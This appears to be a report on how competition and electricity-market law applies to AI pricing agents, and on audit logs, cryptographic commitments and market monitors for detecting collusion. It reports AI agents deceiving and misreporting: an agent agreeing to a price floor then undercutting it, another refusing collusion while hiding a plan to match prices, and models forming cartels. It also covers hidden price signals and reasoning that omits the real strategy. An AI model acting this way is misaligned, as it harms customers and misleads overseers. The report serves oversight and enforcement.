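In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It requires an agreement, which can be informal. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. A claimant needs more, such as evidence that the firms exchanged plans, or that each acted in a way that made sense only if the others did the same.

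Article 101 of the EU treaty goes further by also covering *concerted practices*, in which firms coordinate through contact without reaching an agreement. According to the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or what it expects them to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans, if that contact distorts normal competition.

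A single message can be enough to establish unlawful coordination. If a firm receives a competitor's pricing plans and stays in the market, the Commission presumes that it used them, unless the firm publicly objected or reported the contact to the authorities. A petrol station may display its current price, because drivers use the sign to compare stations. A public statement that it hopes to raise prices next month is riskier, since it commits the station to nothing and is mostly useful to its rivals.

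### A price floor agreed in messages

If the two carriers' agents write to each other and settle on a minimum of $1,600, they have fixed a price. This is illegal under US law whatever its effect, and the people responsible can go to prison. The Commission calls it *collusion by code* when competitors use algorithms to coordinate their prices, and typically treats it as a cartel regardless of market conditions.

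Breaking a price-fixing agreement is no defence to having made it. A firm whose agent agreed to a price floor and then undercut it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the vending-machine contest, would still have made the agreement. The Commission also notes that even misleading information can influence a competitor.

A clear refusal to collude helps a firm's legal position, even if the refusal hides a plan to match competitors' prices, as Claude Fable 5's did. Under the EU rules, a refusal is judged by how the other participants understood it, so matching prices afterwards could pass as lawful adaptation. A firm whose agent ignored the proposal would be in a weaker position. But a firm can be held responsible only if it was aware of the proposal, and it is unclear whether a firm counts as aware when only its agent has read the message.

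Buyers can form cartels too. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, agents cut their payments for a shared link. If those agents had worked for rival firms that agreed on the cuts, EU law would probably treat the agreement as a *buyer cartel*. The firms would face much less legal risk if they negotiated jointly and told the link's owner so.

### Prices matched in silence

Suppose instead that the carriers' agents learn to hold the price at $1,600 without ever exchanging a message. Neither Section 1 nor Article 101 normally covers this. Business at OECD, which represents companies, says that tacit collusion falls outside Article 101 but may sometimes be an abuse of a collective dominant position under Article 102. An authority would then have to prove that the carriers together dominated the market and abused their position.

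EU officials sound more confident. Crofts (2026), in *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*, reports that the acting head of the Commission's competition department sees no need to prove an agreement, because an exchange of sensitive information or a concerted practice is enough. That standard helps against agents that contact each other but does little about agents that only watch prices.

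Competitors can use prices to send each other messages. An agent could post a price of $2,600 in the middle of the night, when nobody is buying, and withdraw it ten seconds later, once its rival has responded. The Commission warns that competitors can communicate through public announcements. In the early 1990s, the US government accused airlines of negotiating this way, through fares they announced for future dates and then changed or withdrew.

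Rivals can also make contact before their agents start to trade. In the simulation of four electricity generators, training drew on information about the whole market. Rivals that pooled their private costs and bids to train agents in this way would have exchanged sensitive information, even if the finished agents never communicated.

### The RealPage case

The main US case on shared pricing software concerns rents. In August 2024 the federal government and several states sued RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two complaints about agreements:

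- Landlords gave RealPage private data on applications, renewals and occupancy, and the software used the data to price their competitors' flats.
- Each landlord agreed with RealPage to use software that both knew was designed to align prices.

The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its core is a set of limits on data:

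| Type of data | May RealPage use it to recommend a rent? | May RealPage use it to train a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Yes | Yes |
| The same owner's private data | Yes | Yes, if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Other owners' private data | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes, under the same limits on age and active leases |

RealPage faces further limits on the rent figures and local detail it can use in training. It must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

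The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a sham because fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. He is right that public data doesn't excuse an agreement, but the settlement still lets competing landlords take recommendations from the same program.

For the two batteries in the Australian example, similar limits would stop a supplier from using South's charge level to set North's price. This would make a joint objective harder to pursue, but shared code and public forecasts could still align the bids. The 12-month limit would also need to change, because the Department of Justice based it partly on the usual length of a lease. The Commission regards data as historical when it is, for example, several times older than the usual pricing cycle. By that measure, yesterday's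 charge level could be historical in a five-minute market. But an EU court has found that past auction results can still be highly relevant to competitors.

Using the same software as a rival isn't illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The claim did not rest on the hotels pooling confidential data through it. The Commission similarly distinguishes software that uses public data from a tool that combines competitors' sensitive data. It adds that a firm probably breaks the law if it enters a rule such as "match the lowest price plus 5 per cent" into a shared tool, even without an explicit agreement. Britain's competition authority is investigating three hotel chains that used the same data-analytics provider (Conventus Law).

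### California's wider definition

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, it defines a *common pricing algorithm* as any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the definition includes public data. Commercial terms include service levels and output.

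The prohibition is much narrower than the definition. Using or distributing such an algorithm is illegal only if it is part of an agreement to restrain trade or involves coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendation. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

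If several cloud companies each charged 1 per cent more than yesterday's rental index, their rule might count as a common pricing algorithm, but it would be lawful if each company chose it independently. The California bill mainly makes it easier to bring a case. A claimant in federal court generally has to allege facts that rule out independent action, whereas a claimant in California only has to show that an agreement is plausible, and then prove it later.

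California's law covers all industries. New York's covers only rental housing (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*).

### A supplier and a buyer

The electricity supplier, computing provider and carrier in the load-shifting deal don't compete with each other, so they may bargain over price and disclose their costs. EU rules generally protect exchanges of information between a supplier and a buyer that are directly related to their contract and necessary to improve production or distribution. A buyer may show one carrier's offer to another to get a lower price, but it may not pass messages between carriers to help them keep prices up.

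The legal assessment changes when the two sides of a deal also compete. The Commission gives the example of two chemical producers, one in northern Europe and one in the south, that swap part of their output to save on transport. The swap itself raises no concern, but to find a fair price, the producers tell each other their production and transport costs, which could help them collude. The Commission suggests a price formula that doesn't reveal those costs.

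Two carriers that swap fibre capacity between cities would face the same problem. An equal split of the surplus depends on each side's true costs, which competitors should not reveal to each other.

### Cooperation that the law permits or requires

Mobile operators may share networks under certain conditions. The Commission sees little risk in sharing masts and sites, more in sharing active radio equipment and the most in pooling spectrum. The operators must keep setting their own prices and be free to expand their own networks. They may exchange sensitive information only if it is strictly necessary for the shared network to work. Agents that divide a shared cell's capacity could therefore exchange data on its current load, but not on next month's tariffs.

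Regulators can require coordination as well as permit it. EU authorities can allow for roaming and infrastructure sharing when they grant spectrum rights. EU law also obliges operators to meet reasonable requests for wholesale roaming at capped prices, which means agreeing on terms with another operator so that its customers' phones work when they travel.

Electricity firms have to coordinate through the grid operator. They report outages, follow reliability standards and cut demand when the operator orders it in an emergency. These duties don't justify side conversations between firms. Where the law requires firms to share information, the Commission expects them to share only what they must, in aggregated form where possible. NERC, the grid-standards body, likewise tells participants in its meetings not to discuss prices or costs.

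The same message can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Suppose an agent writes, "Our battery will offer nothing between five and seven." The grid operator needs this information to keep the power on, but a rival battery owner could use it to raise its price for those two hours. Whether the message is lawful depends on who receives it, what that recipient can do with it and whether the shared task requires it, so a filter that looks only for suspicious words would miss the difference.

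### Rules against manipulating electricity markets

Electricity regulators can also act against a firm that has agreed nothing with anyone. The EU's rules are in a regulation known as REMIT, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) tightened. It defines market manipulation to include:

- orders or other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price;
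- conduct by one or more persons that secures an artificial price, unless they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice;
- false information that feeds a benchmark, if the sender knew or ought to have known that it was false.

REMIT's definition of misleading signals doesn't mention intent, so the regulation might cover some cases where agents learned to charge high prices without communicating. A regulator would still have to show that the price was artificial and not just the result of scarcity.

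The regulation's ban on insider trading can also apply to shared bidding software. What a battery owner tells a firm that trades on its behalf about its pending orders can be inside information if it is precise, not public and likely to move prices. A supplier that used North's pending orders to bid for South could therefore break the ban, even if neither owner had agreed to anything.

REMIT calls it *algorithmic trading* when a program sets terms such as the price, quantity or timing of an order with little or no human intervention. This covers a language model as well as an optimiser. A firm that trades this way must:

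- test and monitor its systems, and set limits that prevent faulty orders and disorderly markets;
- notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators;
- keep records for five years on its strategies, limits, controls and tests that are good enough for the regulator to check compliance.

The duty to notify has applied since 7 May 2024, according to an open letter from ACER. The required records describe how the trading system works, but the rule doesn't expressly require a firm to keep every message its agent exchanged while bargaining. ACER can investigate cross-border cases and inspect business premises, but only national authorities can impose fines for manipulation.

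REMIT may also cover some data centres as buyers. It treats supply contracts as wholesale products if the customer could use more than 600 gigawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 68 megawatts.

In the United States, a FERC rule prohibits fraud in connection with wholesale electricity sales, including false statements and misleading omissions. FERC must show that the firm acted intentionally or recklessly. An agent that reported a working battery as broken to push up the price would be an obvious case, but FERC would probably need to show what the people in charge knew or ignored. Other FERC rules require sellers at market-based rates to give grid operators and market monitors accurate information, and to keep the data behind their prices for five years.

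### Networks and rented computing power

REMIT applies only to energy, so in a combined deal its duties would cover the electricity but not the processors or the network path. Telecoms regulators can cap wholesale prices, forbid an operator to discriminate between customers, or order it to open its network. Unlike REMIT's rules for algorithmic traders, these powers apply to the terms offered rather than the program that sets them.

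The closest US counterpart for computing power is commodities law, which bans fraud and price manipulation in both futures and the underlying market. The law counts services as commodities if futures trade on them. Approving the delayed GPU futures would therefore strengthen the case for applying the ban to a cloud company that changed its posted rates to move the futures' settlement price. General competition law applies to both goods in any case.

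### Deployer, supplier or developer

The firm that uses the agent answers for it first. The Commission compares an algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction or control, so a firm can't avoid liability by arguing that a program chose the price. US authorities have also pursued the users of RealPage's software. The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

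Another landlord, Willow Bridge, manages more than 240,000 homes. Under a settlement described in the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), it may not use software that pools data from different owners, even when all of them are its own clients. If it buys pricing software, it must obtain a certificate of compliance from the supplier or accept a monitor. The government may also inspect the code of its in-house program. A buyer of bidding software could ask its supplier for a similar certificate before any regulator required one.

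Software suppliers can be liable too, as RealPage's case shows. In the EU, a supplier that passes sensitive information between competitors is liable if it meant to contribute to their common aim, and either knew what they were doing or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A client may escape liability if it did not know the supplier was sharing its data and could not reasonably have foreseen it. A European battery owner might find that harder to argue now that Eschenbaum has published evidence of such a pattern in Australia.

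The EU test would be hard to meet for the developer of a general-purpose language model, because the developer usually doesn't know who the competing sellers are or what their agents write. Published experiments in which a model forms cartels weaken a developer's claim of ignorance, but knowing that a model tends to collude is not the same as knowing about a particular cartel. A developer that also ran a pricing service for several rivals would be in much the same position as RealPage.

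### Does the law reach too far?

A columnist in Mint warned nine years ago that competition law was ill-suited to algorithms that learned to collude. He now argues that the legal doctrine that does cover AI agents may apply too broadly. His example is two language models acting as sellers that were not told to coordinate and could not communicate.

If a firm is liable for its agent as it is for an employee, telling the agent to maximise profit could make the firm liable for a strategy that nobody chose or understood. The firm can't avoid this by telling the agent to ignore competitors, because responding to their prices is part of competing. An agent may also receive thousands of messages a day, and under the EU presumption a single unanswered one could count against the firm.

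Holding a firm responsible for its agent doesn't make everything the agent does illegal. If selling agents only watch each other's prices and have no contact, their firms would probably not be liable under Section 1 or Article 101 as the law stands. Firms can also rebut the EU presumption, and they can instruct their agents to reject proposals about prices. If firms could avoid liability by blaming the program, they would have a reason to let agents fix prices and avoid looking at the results.

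The concern is more convincing when agents exchange messages than when they set prices without communicating. A firm whose agent talks to competitors all day needs a way to show which proposals the agent received and how it responded. When agents keep prices high without any contact, the more likely failure is that customers overpay even though nobody has broken competition law.

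## Recording a negotiation and proving what happened

A firm whose agent bargains with competitors may one day have to prove that the agent turned down a proposal to fix prices. Eschenbaum could examine the Australian batteries because the market publishes every bid, but private bargaining leaves no record unless somebody keeps one. An article on PYMNTS gives the example of agents that haggle over the last seat on a flight. They could reach a cartel-like outcome in unrecorded exchanges that people might not be able to read, and an investigator would have no evidence to start from. *Agentic Copyright* similarly argues that when agents communicate in non-human channels, it may be hard to establish that they colluded, let alone whether they did so tacitly or explicitly.

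The firm could save its agent's messages, but it could also edit them later. An agent's record of itself can't bind a third party, according to *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. To bind a third party, the firm needs a *tamper-evident log*, a record in which other people can detect later changes and deletions.

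### What to write down

| Item | In the load-shifting deal | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | The three firms and the key with which each agent signs | Who made each offer |
| Mandates | The supplier's limit of $3,400 and its six o'clock deadline | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Software version | The exact program or model, with its instructions and settings | How the same agent behaves in a new test |
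| Inputs | Power prices of $400 and $60 per MWh, and any data from other firms | What the agent knew, and whether it had a rival's secrets |
| Offers | Every proposal, counter-offer and refusal, with its time and expiry | How the parties reached the price |
| Accepted terms | $1,467 to the computing provider and $1,267 to the carrier | What each firm owes |
| Delivery | Meter readings in both regions and data rates on the route | Whether the firms kept their promises |

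An investigator needs the exact software version to run the price-cut test from *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* on the same agent. If the firm rents a language model and the developer has withdrawn that version, nobody can run the test. The firm should therefore arrange in advance for someone to preserve the version.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more general list for agents that use software tools. Each entry records what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed as a result. It also records the agent's sources, its code version and who gave it the task. Keeping these in separate fields makes a long record easier to search. In one test, a plain text search for rule checks returned about one relevant entry in 77, and a search for delegated tasks returned one in 13. Searches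 of the structured fields returned only relevant entries.

Common record formats are at an early stage. The draft *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level, but makes signatures optional. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the messages themselves. Firms that bargain would still have to agree on how to record a price, its expiry and an acceptance.

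They also have to decide who writes the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user, the agent and the outside service to each keep a record, with a shared reference linking them. In their example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent, and she gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Only linked records can show which of the three agents went wrong. In another IETF draft, the log's operator signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own history. This helps only if the operator is independent of the firm that runs the agent.

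### Signatures, numbers and hashes

Each agent in the load-shifting deal would sign its logged messages with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since. If the recipient signs a receipt, it can't later deny having received the offer. Each message would also carry a sequence number, so a jump from 16 to 18 in the record shows that a message is missing.

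But the firms hold the signing keys, and two of them could agree on a new version of events and sign that instead. The next safeguard is a *hash function*, such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 32-byte value called a hash. Changing $1,467 to $1,567 produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

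hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A change to offer 17 changes its hash and every later hash. Anyone outside the two firms who saved one of the later hashes before the change can show that the log no longer matches it. If no outsider has one, the firms can recalculate the whole chain and backdate it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals the record of an agent's whole session, therefore adds a timestamp from an outside service.

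### How 640 bytes can cover a million entries

To prove that the first entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, the keeper has to supply a hash for every later entry, or about 32 megabytes. A *Merkle tree* requires far less data. To build one, the keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, the *root*, remains.

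Suppose the log has eight entries and the carrier wants to prove that the fourth is its offer of $1,267. It supplies the offer and three hashes:

1. The verifier hashes the offer and combines the result with the hash of entry 3.
2. It combines that with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. It combines that with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.

If the result equals the root, the offer is in the log. Three hashes are enough because 2³ = 8, and each further hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover:

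size of proof = 32 bytes × log₂(number of entries), with the logarithm rounded up

A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Microsoft, which offers such a log as a service, has verifiers rebuild the root themselves and then check the log's signature on it. Otherwise, a badly written program might accept whatever root the log supplied.

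The same tree can show that nobody has altered earlier entries. A *consistency proof* supplies the hashes needed to confirm that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes for this, by the formula in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

### A keeper with two logs

A dishonest log keeper could maintain two logs, showing the supplier one in which the computing provider accepted $1,467 and the computing provider another in which it accepted $1,600. Each log would have a valid root, and every proof would be valid against the root of its own log. The two firms would discover the fraud only if they compared roots.

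Independent *witnesses* can make this comparison. A witness signs a new root only if a consistency proof connects it to the last root it signed. If there are three witnesses and each root needs two signatures, two conflicting roots would need four signatures. At least one witness would therefore have to sign both roots, and its signatures would be evidence against that witness.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish each root on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same value. Their recorder added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the roots cost $2.30 for 100,000 events, with one root for every hundred. At those rates, a deal with 40 messages would need about 20 kilobytes of storage, and publishing its root would cost about a quarter of a cent. The system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and duplicate history in the tests, but these used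 mostly artificial workloads and a test blockchain. The researchers recommend a public blockchain mainly for parties that never agreed on a neutral keeper. Firms that already have a contract can name a keeper in it, which is simpler and may be cheaper.

### The precedent of web certificates

Logs of this kind already protect the web. When a browser connects to a bank, the site presents a certificate in which a *certificate authority* vouches that the site's key belongs to the bank. A careless or compromised authority could vouch for an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which the bank can search for certificates it never requested.

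Authorities take part because the main browsers reject certificates that break the logging rules. In one week in late 2025, 16 authorities mishandled routine changes to the logs and issued certificates that some or all of these browsers refused, according to agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025).

The system is weaker in practice than in theory. Authorities did not want to wait for a log to update its tree, so the log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that browsers check the promise but not whether the log has kept it. A dishonest authority could therefore get a false certificate accepted with the help of two dishonest logs. The designers expected browsers to compare roots with one another, but no browser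 is known to have done so. Chrome checks a small sample of certificates against Google's own records, so this check relies on Google.

The logs are not always independent of the authorities either. Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026) shows that Sectigo and DigiCert each use their own logs alongside logs run by Google. An AI model built the dashboard, and Valsorda had not reviewed its code. Kong's *CTng* (2026) still lists parallel logs among the system's basic weaknesses. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft for a new kind of certificate, would address this by having other parties check and sign the log.

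Three firms in a deal would find some of this easier because they know each other and can compare roots after every negotiation, which billions of browsers can't. But they would need a faster log, because a five-minute market runs 288 rounds in 24 hours. A payment service could enforce logging, as browsers do, by refusing to pay for any deal whose terms aren't in the log. The firms wouldn't have to design everything themselves, because the IETF has published a general standard for logging signed statements, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026).

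The comparison fails on one important point. A false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so the browser can require proof that it was logged, but a message proposing a price floor only has to reach the other seller, who can act on it without that proof. Refusing payment for unlogged deals would force firms to log their final terms, but not what their agents said to each other beforehand.

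### Secret bids that others can check later

Certificates are public, but offers shouldn't be. If rival carriers could read each other's offers in the log, each would notice a price cut at once, which is the condition that tacit collusion needs. The log can hold a *commitment* to each offer instead:

commitment = H(offer, r)

Here r is a long random number that the bidder keeps secret. If the hash didn't include r, a rival could work out the bid in far less than a second by hashing every whole-dollar price from $600 to $2,600 and checking which one matched.

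Suppose two carriers bid for the route. Both post commitments by two o'clock, and a minute later they reveal their offers and random numbers. Anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that neither carrier changed its offer after seeing the other's. The buyer doesn't know either offer before the deadline, so it can't leak one to a carrier it favours. A carrier that dislikes how the bidding is going could refuse to reveal its offer, so the rules should make it forfeit a deposit if it does.

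Commitments can also help a cartel. A carrier that has promised its rival to ask for at least $1,600 can privately show the rival its offer and random number, which the rival can check against the log before the deadline. Polling stations use secret ballots partly to stop voters from giving similar proof to someone who has paid for their vote. Opening the offers only to a neutral party would keep losing bids from competitors, but it wouldn't stop two bidders from proving their bids to each other.

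The method also works for information other than bids, and *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) uses it for sensitive details in the record of an agent's actions. In the load-shifting deal, the supplier could commit to its $3,400 limit before the talks and reveal it only to an arbitrator. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so a firm can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

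A hash can't be turned back into the text, however. If the firm deletes an embarrassing message, the log will show that the message existed but not what it contained, so the contract should require someone other than the firm to hold the encrypted copies.

### Proof that a particular program ran

A log may name one program when another did the bargaining. *Attestation* is a signed statement from secure hardware about which program the hardware is running. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An investigator compares this hash with the one in the log.

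Running language models in the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 slows most queries by less than 7 per cent, according to a 2024 benchmark. Physical access is a bigger problem. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD hardware using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A computing provider has physical access to its own servers and may have a reason to lie. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence when a neutral party houses the machine.

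### Proof that a calculation is correct

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. With the payment protocol AP2, for example, a supplier could prove to a seller that the agreed payment is no higher than the ceiling the supplier committed to, without revealing that ceiling. With a suitable kind of commitment, the proof is smaller than a kilobyte and a computer can produce it in a fraction of a second.

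Proving what a language model did is much harder, because the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. A five-minute market would complete three rounds in that time, and a negotiation involves many runs of models that may be far larger. Newer methods may be faster, but for now it makes more sense to prove simple facts about a deal, such as that it stays within the mandate, and to use attestation for the model.

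Neither method can tell whether the inputs were true. If the computing provider overstates its cost, a flawless proof would confirm the inflated payment.

### Did the firms deliver?

Electricity is the easiest of the three goods to check, since both sites already have meters for billing. If the computing provider moved 10 MWh of work, consumption should fall in the first region and rise in the second. But a meter measures the whole site, so its error depends on the site's total consumption. If the site normally uses 100 MWh in an afternoon and the meter is accurate to 0.5 per cent, the reading could be wrong by 0.5 MWh, or 5 per cent of the promised move.

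It is harder to prove that the deal reduced consumption. If jobs were already due to finish at two o'clock, consumption would have fallen anyway. The provider could commit to its job schedule before the talks begin and reveal it when it claims payment. A provider that expects a heatwave might still pad the schedule with extra jobs, so the supplier should compare it with schedules from ordinary afternoons.

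A customer that rents processors needs different checks. Attestation can help to confirm that a chip is a genuine H100, but not that the customer is getting its full capacity. To check capacity, the customer can send small tasks with known answers and time the results. A one-minute test every hour uses 1.7 per cent of the rented time, which costs about 3 cents at $2.00 an hour. The tests have to come at random times, because a provider that knows when to expect one can deliver full capacity for just that minute. If the provider delivers too little in one minute out of ten, 22 random tests have a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

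*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents could carry signed credentials, including ones that confirm access to a certain amount of computing power and memory. A buyer could use these to choose whom to approach, but a credential issued last month doesn't show that the machines are free now.

Network tests have a similar weakness, because a carrier can recognise test traffic and give it priority. Both ends of the route should instead record the rate and delay of the real data. The carrier's and the computing provider's readings should match, and an arbitrator can use any discrepancy to decide what to investigate.

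### Messages that never reach the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder protects the events it receives but isn't guaranteed to receive every event. It also can't guarantee that entries are trustworthy if they were written after an attacker took over the machine.

Racioppi's design tries to close the first gap by sending every action through a gateway. The gateway checks each action against a signed mandate, blocks it if it doesn't conform and logs the decision. Outside services accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't bypass it. Racioppi is still building the system and has published no measurements. Even if it works as planned, it controls only the connections that the firm has routed through it. Two sales managers can still reach an agreement by telephone, and the gateway would then record only the steps their agents take to carry it out.

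An agent could also hide a message to a rival inside a permitted one. For example, an offer of $1,607 instead of $1,600 might be a signal, and Racioppi accepts that the gateway can't stop this. A complete log would preserve such amounts, so an investigator could spot a pattern later.

### Reasons that don't explain the price

A language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Proposals differ on whether to record this reasoning, which could be mistaken for proof of guilt or innocence. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) includes it in the record of each decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and developers may forbid customers to log it.

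In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models play the pricing game from the 2020 and 2024 experiments, and compared the causes each model mentioned with those that statistically predicted its prices. On the profit scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and GPT-5 scored 0.56.

GPT-5's explanation of what influenced its prices was the most accurate of the nine, so an auditor looking for false explanations would have passed it. Sonnet 4.5's explanation was among the least accurate, but its output included an explicit intention to cooperate, and its prices matched that intention. An auditor might have caught it by reading its stated intentions but would have learned little from its explanations. With three sellers, both models still earned more than the competitive profit, though results varied widely and each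 model had only six runs. The scores also measure only profit, and Lee and Park didn't test whether a seller would punish a price cut, so some of what they call collusion may be something else.

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared the private notes, public justifications and standard disclosure fields that pricing agents wrote under supervision. Some justifications left out a strategy that was in the notes, and in other cases the notes didn't reveal it clearly either. The disclosure field was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable. A written reason is therefore useful as a lead, for example if it mentions a competitor's unpublished plans, but an innocent explanation shouldn't clear an agent whose behaviour looks suspicious.

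### A correct record of a harmful program

The shared battery software shows the limits of good records. Suppose the supplier's program does hold back North's power to protect South's revenue. Attestation would confirm that the program named in the log was running, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that it calculated the bid correctly, and the meter would confirm that North stayed idle. Every check would succeed, but customers would still pay more because somebody designed the program this way. To discover that, an investigator would have to read the code or test how the bid changes when South's profit is left out of the calculation.

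## How neutral parties could detect and deter collusion

A tamper-evident log helps only if someone without a stake in the deal reads it and can act on what it shows. US electricity markets have had independent monitors like this for years. Markets for computing power and network capacity have no equivalent, so firms and regulators there would have to decide who should monitor them.

### Six candidates

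A *neutral party* runs, records, checks or polices the negotiation and has no stake in the deal. It stops being neutral if the firms it watches *capture* it, that is, get it to serve their interests.

| Candidate | Data it sees | What it can do | Who pays it | How firms could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Orders and trades on its own platform | Fine or expel members, cancel trades | Traders, through fees | It may go easy on the traders that bring most of its business |
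| Grid operator | Every bid, and the state of plants and power lines | Cap bids, propose new rules | Market users, through charges | The firms it supervises often vote on its rules |
| Independent market monitor | The grid operator's data, and often generators' costs | Publish findings, refer cases | Market users, usually through the grid operator | The operator could cut its budget or tone down its reports |
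| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Order firms to hand over records, impose fines | Taxpayers, or levies on the industry | Political pressure, or staff who hope for industry jobs |
| Industry registry | Agents' identities, and the logs members submit | Suspend members | Members | Large members could write rules that keep out newcomers |
| Automated mediator | Offers and messages that pass through it | Block, rank or recommend offers | Whoever deploys it | Its owner sets its instructions, and agents may learn to manipulate it |

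None of the six combines complete data with speed and the power to punish. An exchange for computing power would miss the private contracts that appear to carry most of the value. Only an automated mediator could stop a message before a rival reads it. The judicial part of Agoran, which warns hostile agents, is an early example of such a mediator. However, a small error in a program like this could affect every negotiation at once. A registry run by competitors would give them a reason to meet, so it would need its own staff to handle members' data.

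### How US electricity markets are watched

FERC requires the grid operators it regulates to have a market monitor. A monitor reviews the market's rules, reports on whether prices are competitive and refers suspected violations to FERC, but it can't fine anyone. PJM's monitor is an outside company, while California's is a department of the grid operator.

Grid operators can act on a high bid without waiting for an investigation. Suppose a plant that normally bids $40 per MWh bids $300 when a full power line shuts out its rivals. In several US markets, software compares the bid with the plant's usual level and calculates how much it would raise the market price. If both the gap and the price increase exceed set limits, the software replaces the bid with the usual one. This works whether the high bid came from market power, tacit collusion or a badly trained program. But someone has to estimate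 what a competitive bid would be. That is fairly easy for a gas plant, whose main cost is fuel, and harder for a battery, whose main cost is the revenue it gives up by not selling later.

In one of the best-known referrals, California's monitor noticed a pattern in the bids of a trading arm of the bank JPMorgan and reported it to FERC. Between September 2010 and November 2012, the company's bids led grid operators in California and the Midwest to run plants that were usually too expensive to compete. The operators then owed the company separate payments for costs the market price didn't cover. California's grid operator changed its rules, but the company switched to new strategies, and FERC's investigators eventually counted 12. In July 2013 the company agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It neither admitted nor denied the violations.

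That case involved one firm, and coordination between rivals can be harder to see in bids. In 2006 KeySpan, a large seller of generating capacity in New York City, signed a financial contract with Morgan Stanley that paid KeySpan more when the price of capacity rose. Morgan Stanley signed an offsetting contract with one of KeySpan's competitors, so KeySpan in effect profited from the competitor's sales as well as its own. It kept bidding as high as the rules allowed. FERC's staff reported in 2008 finding no manipulation, but the Department of Justice treated the contract as an illegal agreement, and in 2010 KeySpan agreed to pay $12 million. The contract could not be seen in the bids, so a monitor of AI agents would also need access to their principals' side contracts.

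A monitor also needs protection from the organisation that pays it. In 2007 Joseph Bowring, who led PJM's monitoring unit, told FERC that PJM's managers had interfered with his work. The unit became a separate company the following year.

### Why most alarms can be false

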